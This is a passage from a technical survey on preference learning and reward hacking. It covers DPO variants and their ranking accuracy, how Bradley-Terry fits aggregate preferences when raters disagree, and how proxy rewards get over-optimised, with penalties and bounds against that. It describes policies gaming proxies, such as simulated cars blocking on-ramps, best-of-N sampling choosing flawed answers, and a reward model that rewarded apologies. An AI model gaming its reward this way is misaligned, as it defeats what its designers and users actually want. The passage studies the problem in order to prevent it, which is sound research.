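This only partly repairs the problem. In the example with $\epsilon=0.01$, a margin of 1 makes the regret part of the bound 0.006 for the model that scores everything 0. The other part is about 0.994, so the bound still allows an error of 100%. With no margin, the inequality is the familiar bound of the logistic risk divided by 0.693. For a model that ranks every pair correctly, with a score difference of 2, the bound on the error is 18% without a margin and 24% with a margin of 1. Mohri and Zhong describe a margin as necessary for consistency, which is more than these theorems show.

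A margin may still help in training, because it keeps the model learning from pairs that it ranks correctly by only a little. Their method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the answers, so the margin between paraphrases is close to zero. They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with the same margin for every pair and no reference model. The table shows the share of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers, that an 8-billion-parameter model ranked correctly.

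| Pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More different half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The gains are small except on the most similar pairs, where they are much larger than the variation between runs. Since SimPO also drops the reference model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the margin. With another model and data set, SA-DPO's answers beat DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts, as judged by a separate model. The standard error of that figure is about 3.5 points.

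One of their controlled tests is hard to interpret. On 100 pairs of nearly identical answers, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. They attribute the gap to DPO forcing a margin on synonyms, but the standard DPO loss has no margin, and the two loss functions are almost the same for nearly identical answers. Some other difference between the runs is a more likely cause.

They also recommend losses that rise more steeply for wrong answers when a model can't produce large score differences. With a margin of 1 and few trainable parameters, final accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)^3$. Accuracy was presumably measured on the training data, because people disagree about such pairs too often for 99.7% to be plausible on new ones. A steeper loss also gives more influence to a few mislabelled or unusual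 pairs, which is why the squared hinge did badly in the worst cases for linear models.

### Do preference-tuned models rank their own training pairs correctly?

As of 2024, preference tuning did not seem to teach models to rank answers reliably. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most preference-tuned models of the time scored below 60% on held-out pairs from common data sets. On one of these sets, four well-known models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for answer length.

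Chen and colleagues also trained models with DPO and tracked individual training pairs. When validation loss reached its minimum, a model with 2.8 billion parameters correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Longer training fixed more of them, but by then the model was overfitting.

Their ranking test compares the probabilities of the two answers, whereas DPO compares how much each probability has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model makes the rejected answer $e^{20}$ times as likely as the preferred one, which can easily happen with long texts. If training reduces this ratio to $e^5$, DPO's margin is 1.5 and its loss is 0.20, well below the 0.69 at a margin of zero. DPO's implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely. The order of the probabilities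 flips only when the loss falls below 0.127. For a ratio of $e^c$ in the reference model, the threshold is $\ln(1+e^{-\beta c})$.

Even perfect training wouldn't always flip the order. If 75% of raters prefer one answer, the best model under the DPO objective multiplies its relative probability by $3^{1/\beta}$, or about 59,000, which is far less than $e^{20}$. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically rank 93% to 99% of pairs correctly for the four models, so this limit can't explain the whole shortfall. But the calculation assumed that nearly everyone would agree whenever all the recorded raters did, which makes those percentages higher.

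They prefer to compare probabilities because a model's answers come from its probabilities. But how a model ranked two given texts did not reliably predict the quality of its new answers. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the share of answers that a judge model preferred to a baseline. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

The 2024 result is best read as a finding about probabilities in models that are now old. The DPO models in Mohri and Zhong's experiments ranked 72% to 77% of held-out pairs correctly, apparently as measured by the implicit reward. So DPO can learn preferences as its own loss measures them and still leave many rejected answers more likely than the preferred ones.

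### DPO when the model can't express the true rewards

Step 2 in the derivation of DPO assumed that the language model could be any distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so only some sets of rewards can appear as its implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues show what DPO does in this case, even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It selects the implicit rewards $r$ that minimise

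$$\sum n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'}\,\|\,p_{y,y'}\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two answers, and $p^*$ and $p$ are the true and implied preference probabilities. If the model can express the true rewards, the sum reaches zero and the numbers of comparisons don't matter. Otherwise DPO projects the true rewards onto the nearest ones available, and the numbers of comparisons determine what counts as near.

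Their example has three answers with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise answer 1 relative to answer 3 only by lowering answer 2, the best answer. With $\beta=1$, the outcome depends on which pairs the raters saw.

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward |
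|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

With the uneven data, DPO makes the best answer the least likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. A reward model that could score the three answers separately would learn the right rewards from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$.

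On the sampled comparisons, though, DPO produced the better ranking. A positive $\theta$ orders the 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 correctly and the other ten incorrectly, while a negative $\theta$ does the reverse. So the surrogate and the share of misranked pairs agree here, and both conflict with the average reward. Anyone who measures ranking error should check whether the pairs in the data resemble the choices that matter when the model is used.

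Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable offsets to the rewards of the training answers. It restricts the offsets to directions that, to a first approximation, don't change which model is best under the reinforcement learning objective. In the example, this allows one shared offset for answers 1 and 2. An offset of 1.5 and $\theta=-0.5$ then reproduce all three preference probabilities exactly, regardless of how many times each pair is compared. In tests on language models, AuxDPO also matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. That is consistent with their explanation, but the offsets could have helped in other ways.

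### When raters disagree about what is best

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. Suppose instead that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Majorities of 60% prefer A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If the data contain each pair equally often, the average win rates are

- 0.6 for A, the average of 0.6 and 0.6,
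- 0.7 for B, the average of 0.4 and 1,
- 0.2 for C, the average of 0.4 and 0.

A Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that such a fit always ranks answers by their average win rate, provided that each answer can have its own score and the best scores are finite. Setting the slope of the loss to zero makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual average win rate. In the example, the best scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, A's predicted win rate is 42% against B and 78% against C. Both predictions are wrong, but they average to the correct 60%.

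Voting theorists call a ranking by average win rate the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo first derived the equation behind the proof, and Bradley and Terry, then Ford, rediscovered it, all assuming that preferences follow the model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result without that assumption, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to language models. The classifier of Sun and colleagues would also rank by average win rate here, since it predicts how often each answer wins.

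For someone whose target is the share of misranked comparisons, B is the wrong winner.

| Ranking | Comparisons ranked wrongly | Lowest Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 26.7% | 0.565 |
| B, A, C | 33.3% | 0.560 |

This is an instance of the earlier result that no convex loss on one score per item is consistent for pairwise disagreement. The simple proof of that result used preferences that form a cycle, but the majorities here don't form one.

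The winner also depends on how developers collect and process the comparisons. If the two answers in each comparison are independent random draws, A comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B comes first when C makes up more. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a few extra versions of C could change which of A and B comes first, even if no rater changes their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win and puts A first.

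Either winner is defensible. No rater ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. But B loses to A in a direct vote, and critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A third possible target is the average benefit to users, which also depends on how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. B then has the higher average, 0.94 against 0.60 for A. If the values are instead 1, 0.1 and 0 for the larger group and 0.8, 1 and 0.9 for the smaller one, A has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.46 for B. Raters who always choose the answer they value more would give identical comparisons in both cases.

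Random variation in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they feel, because people are less consistent when they hardly care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many Bradley–Terry comparisons from a single user would recover that user's values up to a constant, but comparisons from a mixture of users may be less informative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who made each comparison. Developers who might want this target therefore need to record which rater made each choice. They also need more than order consistency, because averaging rewards across groups requires the rewards to be on the right scale.

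## Apply the same questions to a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that rates what it did. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and the policy's return is the total reward it collects on average. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train on a proxy reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed. The policy that maximises average speed has the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never get on.

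A proxy reward has the same role as a surrogate loss, except that higher is better. But surrogate theory makes four assumptions that a proxy reward can break:

- The target is known. The error rate has a formula, whereas nobody has a formula for what people want from an assistant.
- The labels come from the distribution that defines the target. They can be noisy, but more data averages the noise out. Human ratings can be wrong in the same direction every time, for instance by favouring answers that only look right.
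- The data distribution is fixed. A spam filter doesn't change which emails arrive, but a policy's actions help determine which situations it meets. Even when the prompts stay the same, training changes which answers a language model gives.
- A proof connects the two losses. Without a formula for the target, a designer usually has only evidence that the proxy agreed with it on past behaviour.

One can still assume that some true reward exists and work out what would follow. Most of the results below do this.

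### Rewards that never conflict

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, which is a reversal. Like a constant loss, a constant reward never conflicts with any other.

The paper's first example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences between rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third.

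Whether a pair is hackable depends on the available policies. Suppose a policy has to choose between three answers, A, B and C.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 2 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 1/4, otherwise C | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If only the first three policies are available, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy's only error is that it ranks B and C equally. Allowing random choices adds the last policy, which has a higher proxy return than always choosing B but a lower true return.

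Skalse and colleagues make a general argument using such mixtures, in this case all mixtures of the best and the worst policy. Any other policy has the same proxy return as one of these mixtures and the same true return as one, possibly a different one. If the two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them ranks above the policy under one reward and below it under the other. For example, always choosing B has the same proxy return as the mixture with no A and the same true return as the mixture with half A, so the two rewards rank it and the mixture with a quarter A in opposite orders.

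They prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both put all policies in the same order. Hacking remains possible even among nearly optimal policies. In the example, choosing A 90% of the time and otherwise C has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8, while choosing A 85% of the time and otherwise B has returns of 0.85 and 1.85, so the policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return. But if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that neither gives all policies in the set the same return nor puts them in the same order as the original reward. The deterministic policies in a finite environment are such a set.

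This condition is stricter than the one for universally equivalent losses in that it compares all policies, not just optimised ones, but less strict in that it only has to hold in one environment rather than for every data distribution.

A hackable proxy can still be a good one. In the example, A is the best answer under both rewards, and a policy's true regret is at most twice its proxy regret. Cross-entropy and the error rate also rank some pairs of models in opposite orders, yet people use cross-entropy successfully. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair won't necessarily lead to hacking. It matters more how much true return a policy can lose while its proxy return rises.

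### How a small average error becomes a large one

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still select terrible answers. Suppose a language model answers a prompt as follows, and the learned reward is wrong about only one kind of answer.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

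The learned reward has a mean squared error of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.997 with the true reward. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the flawed answer. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, gives the flawed answer more often as N increases.

| N | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
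| 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 10,000 | 0.963 | 0.331 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model, $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error of the learned reward on its answers, and $\pi$ some other policy. The coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

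measures how much more often $\pi$ gives its answers than the original model did. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error on the answers of $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$. For a policy that always gives the good answer, $C^\pi$ is 10 and the limit is about 0.03. For one that always gives the flawed answer, $C^\pi$ is 10,000 and the limit is 1, which is exactly the error it makes.

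This leads to a regret bound. For any policy $\pi$ and any policy $\pi^*$ that one would like to match,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)+\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}+\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$$

where $J$ is the average true reward and $\hat J$ the average learned reward. With the same $\varepsilon^2$, if both coefficients are at most 16, the true regret exceeds the proxy regret by at most 0.08. Unlike the bounds for surrogate losses, this one can get worse during training, because raising the learned reward usually also raises $C^\pi$.

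No algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a true reward and a learned reward with error $\varepsilon^2$ for which the regret is at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C \ge 16$ is an upper bound on the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$. Best-of-N can do worse than this. N has to be large enough to find good answers, but in the worst case the regret from reward errors grows like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case regret scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rather than $\varepsilon$.

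### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Huang and colleagues' method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It subtracts a penalty from the learned reward: a constant $\beta$ times the χ² divergence, which equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$ under their definition. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. It grows much more slowly than the χ² divergence when an answer becomes far more likely than it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

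In the example, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ works well, with an average true reward of 0.89, but the reward falls to 0.78 at $\beta=0.02$ and 0.04 at $\beta=0.01$. The χ² penalty gives 0.90 at both smaller values. It is therefore easier to tune, which matters because nobody can check the true reward to see that β is too small.

Both penalties compare answers, but in longer tasks small changes in behaviour can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues simulate a diabetes patient with a proxy reward that puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original in its actions, yet takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure $\mu$, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. If the proxy reward $\tilde R$ has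 correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ under a base policy, they prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}\right)$$

where the σs are standard deviations under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the whole of $C-1$, not half. The policy must not do anything that the base policy never does.

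For the policy that always gives the good answer in the example above, the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.33, and the actual improvement is 0.36. For the policy that always gives the flawed answer, the bound allows a fall of up to 0.541, and the actual fall is 0.540. A correlation of 0.997 therefore gives a useful guarantee only near the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

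| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | With χ² occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In every case, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while adding the penalty produced one better than the base policy. However, these results use the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best requires the true reward. In the pandemic case, the penalised policy also achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward.

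A KL penalty has another weakness if the proxy can make very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A light-tailed quantity is one whose extreme values are exponentially rare. If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility is unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises the utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward but almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more utility than it has.

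For instance, suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the probability of errors above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.01. The policy behaves normally 99.9% of the time, so its average utility may barely change. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. But they doubt that real errors are independent of utility, so their favourable theorem doesn't directly apply to these models either.

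### Measured over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers usually measure this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller proxy models on its preferences. The standard early study, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, found that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO shows a similar decline.

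Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the newest measurements in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as N increased. This peak grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the gains from extra data diminish rapidly.

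They also derive a ceiling from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6σ. Raising $K$ above 6.4, which corresponds to best-of-N with about 1,600 samples, can't increase that maximum and can do harm, though the formula doesn't predict how much.

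The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fits about as well as its square root. The larger data sets also contained more prompts, from two to 1,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. A gold model is also only a proxy for people's judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on their "true" reward model because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

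*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model then apologised persistently, and training collapsed. A test set with few needless apologies might not have revealed the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations distinguish a reward model's accuracy on fixed data from the performance of the policy trained on it.

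A fall in true reward is common but not inevitable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The paper explains this geometrically. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

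This suggests stopping when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold that depends on the angle. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it requires an upper limit on the angle, which nobody can measure without some access to the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within that angle could start to fall.

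Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a test that doesn't need the true reward. They use pairs of better and worse demonstrations to build a series of policies that improves step by step from the worse behaviour to the better one. They compute the rank correlation between this order and the proxy's ranking of the same policies. The method assumes that the better demonstrations come from an optimal expert. Since the series ends at the expert, the test also can't show how the proxy ranks behaviour unlike any demonstration, which a strong optimiser may find.

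### Is surrogate theory a model of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Surrogate theory is a useful model of it in some respects. It separates disagreement about which model is best from disagreement about how the others rank, and it shows that a surrogate can fail badly even when the target is known, as with the line that was wrong 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues' result also has the form of a regret bound, with extra terms for the change in the distribution.

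An objection to comparing proxy rewards with surrogate losses is that the positive results of surrogate theory cover only the case where the surrogate is calibrated and the model can be any function. In that case, complete optimisation is safe, and the risk is stopping too early. With a flawed proxy reward, complete optimisation can be the most dangerous choice. In the example with three kinds of answers, best-of-N sampling is close to ideal at N = 100, but the true reward falls to zero as N grows further.

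Regret is also a poor measure of danger because, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, an outcome can be far from optimal and still beneficial. They instead compare performance with the value expected if nobody deployed the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. When a robot knocks over a vase, its performance falls slightly below the first value, while in a catastrophe it falls much of the way towards the second. This distinction is rarely needed in surrogate theory because the loss from a wrong label is known in advance.

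An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), argues that giving a sufficiently capable agent a fixed reward for outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. It grants that most reported reward hacking is benign. Its theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

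How worrying this is depends on the numbers. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that optimising an unrelated reward achieves about 0.01, that the safety threshold is 0.5, and that even a capable agent can bring about any given outcome with probability at most one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or at least 2.3 million yes/no comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. The paper calls the requirement prohibitive on the expectation that a single safe outcome would take something like terabytes to specify. The main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups.

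Even under these pessimistic assumptions, a poor proxy can be useful. The paper proves that, for any positive amount of information, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that such policies sometimes differ in quality. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that degree without knowing the true reward.
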